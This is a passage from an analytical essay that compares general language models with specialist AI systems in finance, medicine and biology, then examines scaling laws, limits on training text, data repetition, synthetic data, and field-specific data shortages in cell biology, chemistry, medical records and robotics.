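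Goldfeder and colleagues point out that many large models already send each piece of text through only some of their parameters, so different parts can specialise. They see this design as an admission that generality has limits, and say a system that predicts how proteins fold and also folds laundry probably won't match a protein specialist unless it develops specialised parts of its own. That exception considerably weakens the case for separate narrow models, because a customer can't see whether a model has separate parts for medicine and law, and needs only one supplier either way.

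They also agree that methods that make good use of computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. But they still defend focus. Engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein model, but the model still benefits from working only on proteins. AlphaFold 3 fits this description well, since it has less protein-specific machinery than its predecessor.

Their doubts about today's language models are less convincing. They repeat LeCun's argument that a model that writes one token at a time accumulates errors. If each token is wrong with probability e, the chance that an answer of n tokens contains no error is

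P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance that an answer contains no errors is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. But models that reason at length recheck their work, as R1-Zero learned to do, and AI systems have produced proofs many pages long that a checker accepted in full.

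### The case for a shared model

The main weakness of Drexler's picture, at least as many readers understood it, is the cost of starting from nothing for every task. If each of n fields needs its own model at a cost of C, the total is nC. If all of them adapt one base model that costs F, and each adaptation costs a, the total is F + na. The shared model is cheaper as soon as

n > F / (C − a)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a separate model for one field costs $1 billion, while a shared base model costs $20 billion plus $50 million to adapt it to each field. Sharing is cheaper for 22 or more fields, and for 100 fields it costs $25 billion instead of $100 billion. Each field also uses a base model with 20 times the budget of a separate model.

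Building many products on one general model has drawbacks. Only a few companies can afford the base model, and a flaw in it may reappear in every product. A large general model also costs more to run than a small one, so companies that need the same task done millions of times have a reason to train a smaller, narrow model on the large one's answers.

An early test came from finance in March 2023, when the data company Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text came from financial documents that Bloomberg had collected over many years. OpenAI released GPT-4, a general model, in the same month, and in later comparisons GPT-4 did better on most financial language tasks, such as answering questions about company reports. This shows that a field's own archive, even an excellent one, may not make up for a weaker base model. Financial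 data may still be useful, since GPT-4 had a much larger training budget.

A more recent comparison in medicine supports the same conclusion. ZDNet Korea's *병원들이 돈 주고 쓰는 의료 전문 AI, 챗GPT보다 못하다* ("Specialist medical AI that hospitals pay for is worse than ChatGPT") reports that researchers at New York University put 1,000 questions to three general models and two products sold to doctors. Half the questions were in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and half tested agreement with practising specialists' judgement.

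| System | Exam-style questions | Clinical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The last two, the medical products, rely heavily on searching medical literature and answering from what they find. The researchers suggested that this can make answers worse when the search returns the wrong documents or the model combines them badly. These products also use a language model to write the answer, so they aren't narrow in the way AlphaFold is. The study is better evidence against one way of adapting a general model than against medical training itself.

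### General models on hard diagnoses

In October 2026, the journal Science published Microsoft's study of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, which helps to separate what a general model contributes from what a specialised layer adds. Most medical tests for AI present all the facts at once and offer a choice of answers. Nori, Daswani and colleagues, in *SDBench*, describe a test that is more like a real investigation:

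1. The system receives a short case summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis.
2. At each turn it asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis.
3. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and answers from it. If the file doesn't contain a result, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one.
4. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the correct one on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. The evaluation also adds up the cost of the tests.

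MAI-DxO uses an existing language model rather than a new network. The model plays a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests, challenge one another and consider whether each test is worth the money. Microsoft tried it on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 325 records of emergency patients.

MAI-DxO scored 83.2% on the published cases and 80.3% on the emergency cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. Generalist physicians who could consult reference materials scored 36.1% and 46.8%. Without references, physicians solved only 22% of the published cases, according to SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla*. On the published cases, the system was therefore nearly four times as accurate as doctors working from memory, but 2.3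 times as accurate as doctors using books and the internet, as they usually do.

The general model accounts for most of this lead. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* gives the results for GPT-5 with only a short, simple prompt, and Inc. Russia adds results for the newer GPT-5.5.

| Model | Published cases, alone | Published cases, in MAI-DxO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
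| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | nearly 69% | about 22 points |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 4.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% | about 15 points |

For GPT-5, the gain was 13 more correct diagnoses out of 304. The panel had a larger effect on cost. The tests that GPT-5 ordered on its own would have cost about $8,400 per case, and the panel reduced that by about $3,000. A panel that debates the value of each test seems better at avoiding unnecessary tests than at finding diagnoses that a strong model would miss. GPT-5.5 doesn't quite fit this pattern. It did worse than its predecessor when working alone but better inside the system, so a newer general model isn't automatically better at a given specialist task, and the surrounding procedure can still matter a lot.

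The panel made no clear difference on the emergency cases. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it, possibly because there was little room for improvement. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the unchecked records contain errors at a similar rate, even a perfect diagnostician would lose many points, and 85% may be close to the highest possible score.

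The headline figures make the comparison with humans look stronger than it is. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka doktorları geride bıraktı! Teşhis testinde yüzde 83 başarı* reports that the physicians' score comes from 56 cases, not all 304. That could change the 47-point gap somewhat but is unlikely to explain it. The choice of doctors matters more, because Microsoft tested only generalists working alone, while hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams. The study therefore supports the claim that a general model beats typical generalists on written cases. It can't establish that the model is a superhuman specialist, because the best practitioners didn't take part.

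### Small networks in biology

In biology, dedicated models have beaten much larger ones. One example, from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, is MSA Pairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters. Another is GPN-Star, which has about 200 million parameters. It estimates which changes in DNA are likely to matter, and it has outperformed Evo 2, a genome model with 40 billion parameters.

Like AlphaFold 2, both small models take alignments of related sequences as input, and these already contain a good part of the answer. A position that has stayed the same in almost every species for millions of years is probably important, and a network needs few parameters to learn to recognise that from an alignment. Evo 2 reads genomes as plain sequences, so it has to store such comparisons in its parameters during training. The small models probably share AlphaFold 2's weakness on sequences with few known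 relatives.

These results show that, within one field, a design suited to the data can matter more than model size. They are often cited against large general models, but they don't compare dedicated models with general language models, because Evo 2 is also a biology model, trained on DNA instead of ordinary text.

### What decides the form

Much of the pattern depends on whether the relevant evidence is available in words. Doctors and lawyers write down their cases, reasoning and disagreements, and general models are pre-trained on a great deal of this writing. Nobody describes the atmosphere in sentences in the detail a forecast needs. Even at one token per number, a single global state from GraphCast's data would take more than 600 times as many tokens as DeepSeek's V4 may use at its highest effort setting.

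| Task | Main evidence | Form it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | statutes, judgments, letters | general model |
| Diagnosis from a written file | notes, test results | general model with a good procedure |
| Diagnosis in person | conversation, scans, physical examination | general model combined with dedicated ones |
| Protein structure | sequences, atomic coordinates | dedicated network |
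| Weather | measurements on a global grid | dedicated network |
| Drone racing | camera and motion sensors | small dedicated network |

Speed also matters in the last row, because a racing drone has to react within milliseconds. The boundary between general and narrow models can move. General models already accept images, and developers could in principle train them on other measurements, though a network designed for a sphere or a molecule will usually learn more from the same amount of data.

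A specialist system can combine both approaches, with a general model calling a dedicated one as a tool, as V4 calls a proof assistant. To assess whether a mutation might stop a drug from working, the general model could get a structure from a protein model, read the confidence scores, search the literature and explain the result to a chemist. This is close to Drexler's collection of services, with a general model choosing which service to use. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise want engineers to combine strong specialists into larger systems.

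The reliability of such a combination depends on every step. If the general model sets up the request correctly 95% of the time, the dedicated model is right 90% of the time, and the general model interprets the result correctly 95% of the time, the whole process succeeds about 81% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95), assuming independent errors. A system built around a superhuman protein model may therefore perform worse than the best chemists. A good general model can improve on this rate by noticing implausible results and trying again.

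Microsoft's own study found that general models do most of the diagnosing, but the company is also investing in a more specialised one. Qubit's *Sokkal pontosabban diagnosztizál bonyolult eseteket a Microsoft AI-rendszere, mint a háziorvosok* reports that Microsoft is developing a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, and plans to release it in 2027. Hospitals hold scans, monitor readings and patient histories that never appear on the public web, so a model trained on them would have evidence that no general model has been trained on. Researchers should be better able to judge whether that gives it a lasting advantage when they can compare it with general models from the same year.

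## How much data learning takes and how much text exists

Most specialist systems now start from a general language model, so a shortage of text for pre-training would hold back many fields at once. Whether a shortage occurs depends on how much models gain from additional text and how far developers can reuse or rewrite existing text.

### What another doubling of data buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted the best-known one:

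L(N, D) = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. No model can get below E, because writers can continue most sentences in more than one way. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

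The constants in the original paper turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the formula didn't fit them well. The paper had rounded β too coarsely, and the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

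The table applies it to a model with 70 billion parameters, whose size term is 0.08.

| Training tokens | Data term | Loss | Reduction from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.458 | 2.357 | 0.103 (4.4%) |
| 100 billion | 0.197 | 2.096 | 0.044 (2.1%) |
| 1 trillion | 0.085 | 1.984 | 0.019 (1.0%) |
| 10 trillion | 0.037 | 1.935 | 0.008 (0.4%) |
| 100 trillion | 0.016 | 1.914 | 0.004 (0.2%) |

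Each doubling of the training text cuts the data term by 22%, so each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before. Going from 10 to 20 trillion tokens takes a thousand times as much new text as going from 10 to 20 billion, and lowers the loss by less than a tenth as much. At one trillion tokens, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, compared with the 16% it would give at the floor.

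The last three rows are extrapolations, since the models behind the formula trained on at most about 500 billion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the runs it was fitted to well, but becomes less accurate as it is extended to larger runs. The table also does not show that more data has stopped being useful to specialist systems. Because the loss is an average, a model could learn a rare skill, such as drafting a particular kind of contract, with almost no change in its loss.

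Developers need a lot of text to make good use of their computing power. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where C is the total, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a fixed computing budget allows either a larger model or more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which used a similar computing budget but had four times as many parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same balance when they trained models on computer code alone.

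*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives how the best ratio changes with the budget:

D / N = K · C^((α − β) / (α + β))

K is a constant. The exponent is close to zero because α and β are almost equal. With the corrected constants it is −0.025, so a hundredfold increase in computing changes the ratio by only about 11%. The amount of text needed therefore grows roughly with the square root of the computing budget, and 100 times the computing requires about ten times the text.

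### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how long the supply of text will last, and later revised their estimate. They put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, with some 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, which works out to about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which accounts for the uncertainty in each number, gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

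Based on experiments with filtered web pages, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to be able to use 10% to 40% of this text for training after removing duplicates. But developers can train on the same text several times, which the researchers counted as multiplying the supply by three to five. After both adjustments, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens at the time of the 2024 revision, and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would grow fortyfold in a little over four years. The median forecast is therefore that a single training run will use the whole effective stock in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Many developers train a smaller model on more text than the best ratio of text to model size would give, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Doing so moderately would bring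 the date forward by about a year.

The forecast of when training text will run out has been revised since its first version, which predicted that high-quality text would run out in 2026, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune also reports that developers have since learned to get more out of the data they have. As of 2026, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* still gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. That range has begun, but the median date, 2028, is two years away.

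*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) states that the high-quality public text used for leading models has been "exhausted", but it cites this as background and does not measure it. The claim can be true even if much of the indexed web remains unused, because the best-filtered collections are much smaller than the whole. DeepSeek's V4 trained on over 32 trillion tokens, about 8% of the effective stock. Many leading companies don't publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how close the largest runs have come to using all of it.

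Other sources of human text would not delay exhaustion much. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using private messages and closed social networks would delay it by about a year and a half, but this would gravely violate users' privacy. In principle, people could also be paid to write. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. That is impractical for general pre-training, though a narrow field may need so much less text that paying experts makes sense.

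### Reading the same text again

The cheapest response to a shortage is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what this is worth. They assumed that each further pass over the data is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before it, so the total value is a geometric series. In a slightly simplified form,

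D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R / R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of passes. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been as useful as all the passes together. R* is a constant, estimated at 15.4 from 182 training runs. At that value, each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

With four passes, R is 3, and the formula gives

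D′ = U + 15.4 U × (1 − e^(−0.195)) = 3.7 U

The model has processed four times the text and gained almost as much as from four times as much fresh text. With 40 passes, R is 39, and

D′ = U + 15.4 U × (1 − e^(−2.53)) = 15.2 U

Over 40 passes through the same text, the average pass is worth 38% as much as a pass through an equal amount of new text, and the 40th is worth 8%. The total never exceeds the equivalent of 16.4 passes through new text, no matter how many times the same text is repeated.

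The experiments support the figure for four passes well. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens for four passes ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. The figure for 40 passes is too optimistic, because in some of Muennighoff and colleagues' long runs, including those with 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training. They left such runs out of the fit. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* that the formula assumes the loss never rises during training.

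The loss rises because the model starts to memorise its training text instead of learning patterns that hold in other text. Engineers counter this with regularisation, which covers any method that makes memorising harder. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, much like the penalty on large parameters in AlphaZero's training.

Work in 2026 suggests that earlier experiments had used too little of it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 257 million parameters on only 100 million unique tokens. With ordinary weight decay the loss was 3.88. Much stronger weight decay, with the other settings tuned to match, brought it down to 3.42, a larger improvement than most new architectures achieve at this scale. They then added a second exercise, in which the model predicts the next token after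 a program has hidden some of the earlier ones:

loss = L(x) + λ · L(x̃)

Here x is the original text, x̃ is the version with gaps, and λ is the weight given to the exercise. The exercise lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. Xu and colleagues estimate that it helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, had seemed much better at learning from repeated text than models that predict the next token. Ni and colleagues calculated that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could train on the same trillion tokens about 1,100 times before getting worse. But when Xu and colleagues trained both types with strong weight decay, the two had about the same loss. Much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing diffusion models with badly regularised next-token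 models.

Repeating a small part of the data can do more harm than repeating all of it. Chudnovsky and colleagues kept 90% of the training tokens unique and filled the other 10% with copies of a smaller set of documents. They varied how often each of these documents appeared but kept the total amount of training the same. The damage was greatest at intermediate numbers of repeats. A model with 344 million parameters did worst when about 4.5 million tokens were repeated about 155 times, and it performed no better than a model trained on unique text with two thirds of the computation.

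The loss was at most about 4% higher, but near the lowest achievable loss, even a small reduction takes a great deal of computing, so a small increase wastes a lot of it. The proposed explanation is that a model with limited capacity has to trade off memorising the repeated documents against learning general patterns. A simple statistical model with duplicated examples shows the same peak, so the effect is probably not peculiar to language models.

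The number of repetitions that hurt performance most was lower for larger models. This trend can't continue unchanged, because at 70 billion parameters that number would fall below one. But if the basic pattern holds for large models, mixing a small specialist archive, such as patent judgments, into the general text a hundred times may be one of the worst ways to use it.

### Text written by models

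Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone generated 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. It is harder to generate text that another model can learn from. Developers can have a model write new material freely, rewrite documents that people wrote, or generate many answers and keep only those that a verifier accepts.

Filtering with a verifier has the best record, since it is how systems such as AlphaProof obtain their training data. How well it works depends on the verifier's mistakes. If a share p of the answers is right, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, then the share of right answers among those it accepts is

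p / (p + (1 − p) f)

Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers right, and a verifier filters them to make training data for the next model. If the verifier lets through 1% of the wrong answers, 92% of the training data is right. If it lets through 30%, as a lenient grader of essays might, only 27% is right. Villalobos and colleagues likewise see the most promise for training on model-generated data in mathematics, programming and games, and are unsure whether the benefit extends to ordinary prose.

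Training on unfiltered model output can make models worse. Shumailov and colleagues found that when each model learns from the previous one's text, rare cases gradually disappear and the output becomes more uniform and less realistic, an effect known as model collapse. Rare cases can be lost by chance even if a model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Suppose one document in 1,000 describes a certain rare disease. If the next model trains on 1,000 documents from the first, the chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. In that case, neither the next model nor any later one in the chain will mention the disease.

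That process needs several generations of training in which unfiltered machine text replaces human text. If developers keep the original documents in the mixture, every new model still trains on text about the rare disease. Villalobos and colleagues list mixing human and synthetic text, and making the data more diverse, as ways to reduce the problem. Model collapse is a danger for developers who train carelessly on recent web pages, which now contain a lot of machine-written text, but it doesn't show that synthetic data can't work.

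Rewritten text stays close to its human sources. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) gave models a tenth of the text they would get under the usual ratio. A second model then rephrased each document or turned it into another form, such as a question and answer. Yu and Xiong trained this rewriter with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good writing, faithfulness to the source, and covering what the first model had not yet learned. The rewritten text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as plain repetition. At two of the three model sizes, it gave better results than an equivalent amount of unique human text.

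Part of the gain may come from outside the small collection. The rewriter was built from a language model already trained on far more text, and a commercial model supplied the labels for training the faithfulness judge. Yu and Xiong's checks suggest that the rewrites kept to their sources, but even a faithful rewrite can be clearer than its source because of the rewriter's earlier training.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed most of that doubt in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. In one experiment, they trained a rewriter only on five billion tokens of web text from before 2023, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the rewritten versions. At every size up to three billion parameters, the new model beat the best one trained on the original text alone. The rewriter can't have added any outside facts,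 so the gain must come from presenting the same content in more than one way.

They also extended the scaling law to cover rewriting:

L = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

R now stands for the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and T for the amount of original text. E(R) replaces the fixed floor, because a model trained on rewrites learns a slightly different kind of text from the one used to test it. F is a penalty for repeating the originals. Rewriting also costs computing, so the total budget is

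C = 6ND + 4N_r RD

where N_r is the size of the rewriter. With a rewriter as large as the new model and R at 0.32, rewriting adds about 21% to the cost of training.

When human text was plentiful and the rewriter was an existing outside model, the best share of rewrites for general web text rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest. Roberts and colleagues predicted the largest run's loss to within about 1%, using runs with at most 1/33 of its computing. Engineers could choose a recipe from small experiments and know roughly what they would get, which is close to what maturity means here.

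For mathematics and code, the best training set eventually consisted entirely of rewrites. The outside model that wrote them had learned from better mathematics and code than the web collection contained, and its rewrites passed on some of that knowledge. The new model was trained with about a tenth of the outside model's computing. It beat the outside model on 10 of 16 kinds of text but was slightly worse on average. So a model can surpass the one that wrote part of its training text, at least in some areas. The experiments cover only one round of rewriting with small models, so they can't show whether the gains would continue over many rounds.

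### How much a person needs

People become competent with far less text than any of these models. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and about 160,000 for DeepSeek's V4. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, which is right only at the upper end of the range.

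Larger models learn more from each token, so one might hope to close the gap by making them bigger. Patel replies with the scaling law, which limits how much size can help. At the best split between size and data, the two error terms stand in the ratio β to α. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could grow to fill the space without any increase in loss. The amount of data would then shrink by a factor of

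(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The original constants give a factor of about 9, and the corrected ones give about 7. Xu and colleagues found that the formula is unreliable when data are scarce because it treats the effects of model size and data as independent. In their experiments, a shortage of text hurt larger models more than smaller ones, so the real saving is probably smaller than either figure.

The other methods don't close the gap either. Suppose that infinite model size cut the need for text by a factor of 7, repetition by 16, rewriting by another 5 and the exercise with hidden tokens by 1.3. These gains overlap, but even if they multiplied, they would cut the need by a factor of about 730, and V4 would still need some 200 times as much text as a person. People seem to learn by a better method, not just a well-tuned version of the same one.

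Patel argues that the human genome is too small to contain the results of anything like pre-training, in reply to the common objection that evolution did the equivalent over hundreds of millions of years. The genome holds about three gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. Patel thinks the genome does contain a very good learning method, including what a child pays attention to and finds rewarding. This would explain the human advantage without reducing it, because an engineer who lacks that method still has to supply the data.

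The comparison also leaves out everything people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including it would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 50 billion, V4's 32 trillion tokens are only about 640 times as much. He doesn't think the sensory data explain intelligence, because people who are blind or deaf from birth are just as intelligent as everyone else. This shows that people can do without either sight or hearing, but those who lack one still get data from their other senses. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain by a factor of several hundred.

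Patel's essay does not cover what models learn from their prompts. A language model shown a few examples of an unfamiliar format or a made-up word can often use it correctly at once, without any change to its parameters. On such tasks it can need as few examples as a person. It may be fairer to compare this kind of learning with an educated adult picking up a new task, and to compare pre-training with childhood and schooling together.

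A model keeps what it learns from a prompt only for that conversation, unless someone supplies the same material again. Learning from a prompt also works best when the new task resembles something from training, and the material has to fit in the prompt. Someone who takes in 2,000 words an hour, 40 hours a week, through five years of professional training receives about 20 million words, far more than most current models accept. Prompts may therefore make up for slow learning when a model needs to extend an existing skill slightly, but probably not when it needs to learn a whole profession.

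Companies pay for examples to teach models whole professions, and Patel reports that each new skill takes at least hundreds of experts. He argues that evolution can't explain this part of the difference between people and models, because an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. He concludes that recent progress has come mostly from more and better data, not from more efficient learning. As evidence, he cites Epoch AI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months, because rivals can train on a leading model's answers but can't copy its secret training methods.

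The short lag is only suggestive, since researchers also publish their methods and change employers. There is also some evidence that algorithms are improving. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year. This is partly because models use their data better, though nobody has measured how much of the fall that explains.

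A system that learns slowly can still be economical, because a company trains a model once and then runs as many copies as it likes. Patel himself notes that nobody would train a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, but that the expense of training a model can be spread over billions of sessions. If preparing a model for a field costs $50 million, that is 5 cents per session over a billion sessions, but $5,000 per session over 10,000. Inefficient learning is therefore affordable in common work such as programming and accounting, but a serious obstacle in small specialties. Spreading the cost also doesn't help in a field where too few examples exist.

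## The data that particular fields hold or lack

A field can have too few examples in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. The research organisation Forethought (2026), in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage:

- Quantity: the developer needs more examples of a kind it already has, such as more programming tasks of the same difficulty.
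- Quality: the examples teach the right skill at too low a standard. Maths solutions that skip steps, for instance, may have to give way to complete solutions by experts.
- Coverage: no example shows the skill at all. A developer may have thousands of finished Excel models and no recording of an analyst building one.

Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the quantity of data and assume that new data resemble the old, so they can't predict what it would take to learn a skill that the data don't show. A hundred times as many finished spreadsheets still wouldn't show how an analyst notices a wrong formula and traces it to its source.

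### Cells and molecules

Biologists can produce missing data by experiment. In a perturbation experiment, they alter a cell, for example by switching off a gene or adding a drug, and measure which genes become more or less active. Several groups want to train networks on millions of these measurements to predict how any cell would respond to any treatment, and have had modest success so far.

The datasets have grown quickly. *Tahoe-100M* describes a collection of 100 million cells from 2025. The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory, is planning a successor with Biohub and Tahoe Therapeutics. The drug developers Xaira Therapeutics and PerturbAI (2026) have built their own collections, as has Illumina (2026), which makes sequencing machines.

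| Dataset | Cells | What it covers | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe-100M | 100 million | 1,100 compounds, 50 cancer cell lines | open |
| Arc, Biohub and Tahoe (planned) | over 120 million | 225,000 drug–patient combinations | partners first, then open |
| Xaira's X-Atlas/Pisces | 25.6 million | genes across the genome, seven kinds of cell setting | partly open |
| PerturbAI's atlas | 8 million | thousands of gene changes in living mouse brains | open |
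| Illumina's Billion Cell Atlas (in progress) | over 350 million by July 2026 | gene changes, over 200 cell lines planned | member companies |

Large amounts of cell data are becoming cheap to produce. A laboratory generated Tahoe-100M, a dataset of 100 million cells, in one month, according to UCSF's *Vevo Therapeutics Partners with the Parse Biosciences GigaLab* (2024). UCSF's *Tahoe Therapeutics Raises $30M to Build World’s Largest Dataset* (2025) reports that Tahoe raised $30 million in 2025 to measure a billion cells across a million drug–patient combinations. If that sum covered all the work, each cell would cost three cents and each combination $30.

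Coverage of the possible experiments is much harder to buy. Tahoe-100M has 55,000 combinations of compound and cell line, with about 1,800 cells for each. The planned successor has only slightly more cells but spreads them over four times as many combinations, at about 530 cells each. That is probably a better use of the money, but the possible experiments far outnumber those in either dataset. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes 200 million pairs. Testing every pair in 235 cell lines would take 47 billion experiments and cost about $1.4 trillion at $30 each.

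The figure of 235 cell lines comes from Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*. Their model learned from 564 million cell profiles, but its final training data covered only 15,905 different perturbations. They also note that repeats of the same experiment often agree only modestly, especially when the effect is weak, so data quality is a problem too. Cell lines grown in a dish also differ from living tissue. PerturbAI found that the same gene can have very different effects in different cell types and brain regions.

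Illumina announced in January 2026 that it plans to reach five billion cells in three years, which requires an average of about 140 million a month. In the first six months after the launch, the total reached 350 million, or fewer than 60 million a month, so the pace has to more than double.

Chemists can replace some experiments with calculation. Density functional theory estimates how electrons arrange themselves in a molecule, which gives the molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. A neural network trained on the results can approximate them with a small fraction of the computation. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 140 million density functional theory calculations, which Meta and its partners ran on about 83 million molecular systems. The work took billions of processor-core hours.

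Levine and colleagues put much of their effort into covering a wide range of chemistry. Most earlier calculations dealt with small, uncharged organic molecules of fewer than 50 atoms. OMol25 includes 83 elements, charged molecules, reactions and systems of up to 350 atoms, and the team used at least 14 methods to generate starting structures. The time for one calculation grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system seven times as large takes about 7³ = 343 times as long.

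A dataset's size can exaggerate its variety. *Open Molecular Crystals 2025 (OMC25) Dataset and Models* (2025) presents over 27 million crystal structures, but they are steps in calculations on about 230,000 candidate crystals, which contain 50,000 different molecules. The calculations use density functional theory, which is an approximation, so a network that copies it perfectly will also reproduce its errors. Chemists still need measurements to correct those errors.

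Measurements are scarcest where drug developers most need them. OpenBind, a British consortium, uses automated chemistry and X-rays to determine how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. The British government has invested £8 million in it, according to the student newspaper Cherwell (2026). The consortium plans to produce over 500,000 structures in five years, compared with the 25,000 now available by the University of Oxford's count. Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone* (2026) reports that the first release, in May 2026, contained 800 measurements made in seven months. That is about 114 a month, and the target requires more than 8,000. Nearly all of the release concerns one viral protein, with 699 compounds, according to the University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model*. The release shows that the process works,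 but the consortium has to make it about 70 times faster and apply it to many more proteins.

### Medical records

Hospitals already hold vast numbers of records because they need them to treat and bill patients. But each hospital keeps its own, so nobody has all the cases of a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a hospital group with 500,000 patients would have about five cases, too few to train on, while 200 such groups would have 1,000 between them.

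Medical records from different hospitals are hard to combine. One hospital may give a blood sugar result as 126 milligrams per decilitre and another may give the same result as 7.0 millimoles per litre. Doctors use different words for the same condition, and staff often choose diagnosis codes based on billing needs. If a patient changes hospitals, the first may have a record of the treatment and the second a record of the outcome. The recorded diagnosis can also be wrong, as it was in some of the emergency records that Microsoft used to test its diagnostic system.

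Even perfect records cover only the treatment each patient received. If doctors give a strong drug mainly to the sickest patients, many of them will die, and a network may learn that the drug is harmful. A randomized trial can correct this, but it takes months or years and usually tests only one or two treatments.

Hospitals might train a shared model without showing one another their records, as the drug companies behind OpenFold3 did with their confidential structures. But the hospitals would first have to agree on units, codes and definitions.

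### What robots have never recorded

A robot that handles objects needs recordings that pair its camera images with its motor commands, and the internet contains hardly any. Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at that time held about one year of recordings.

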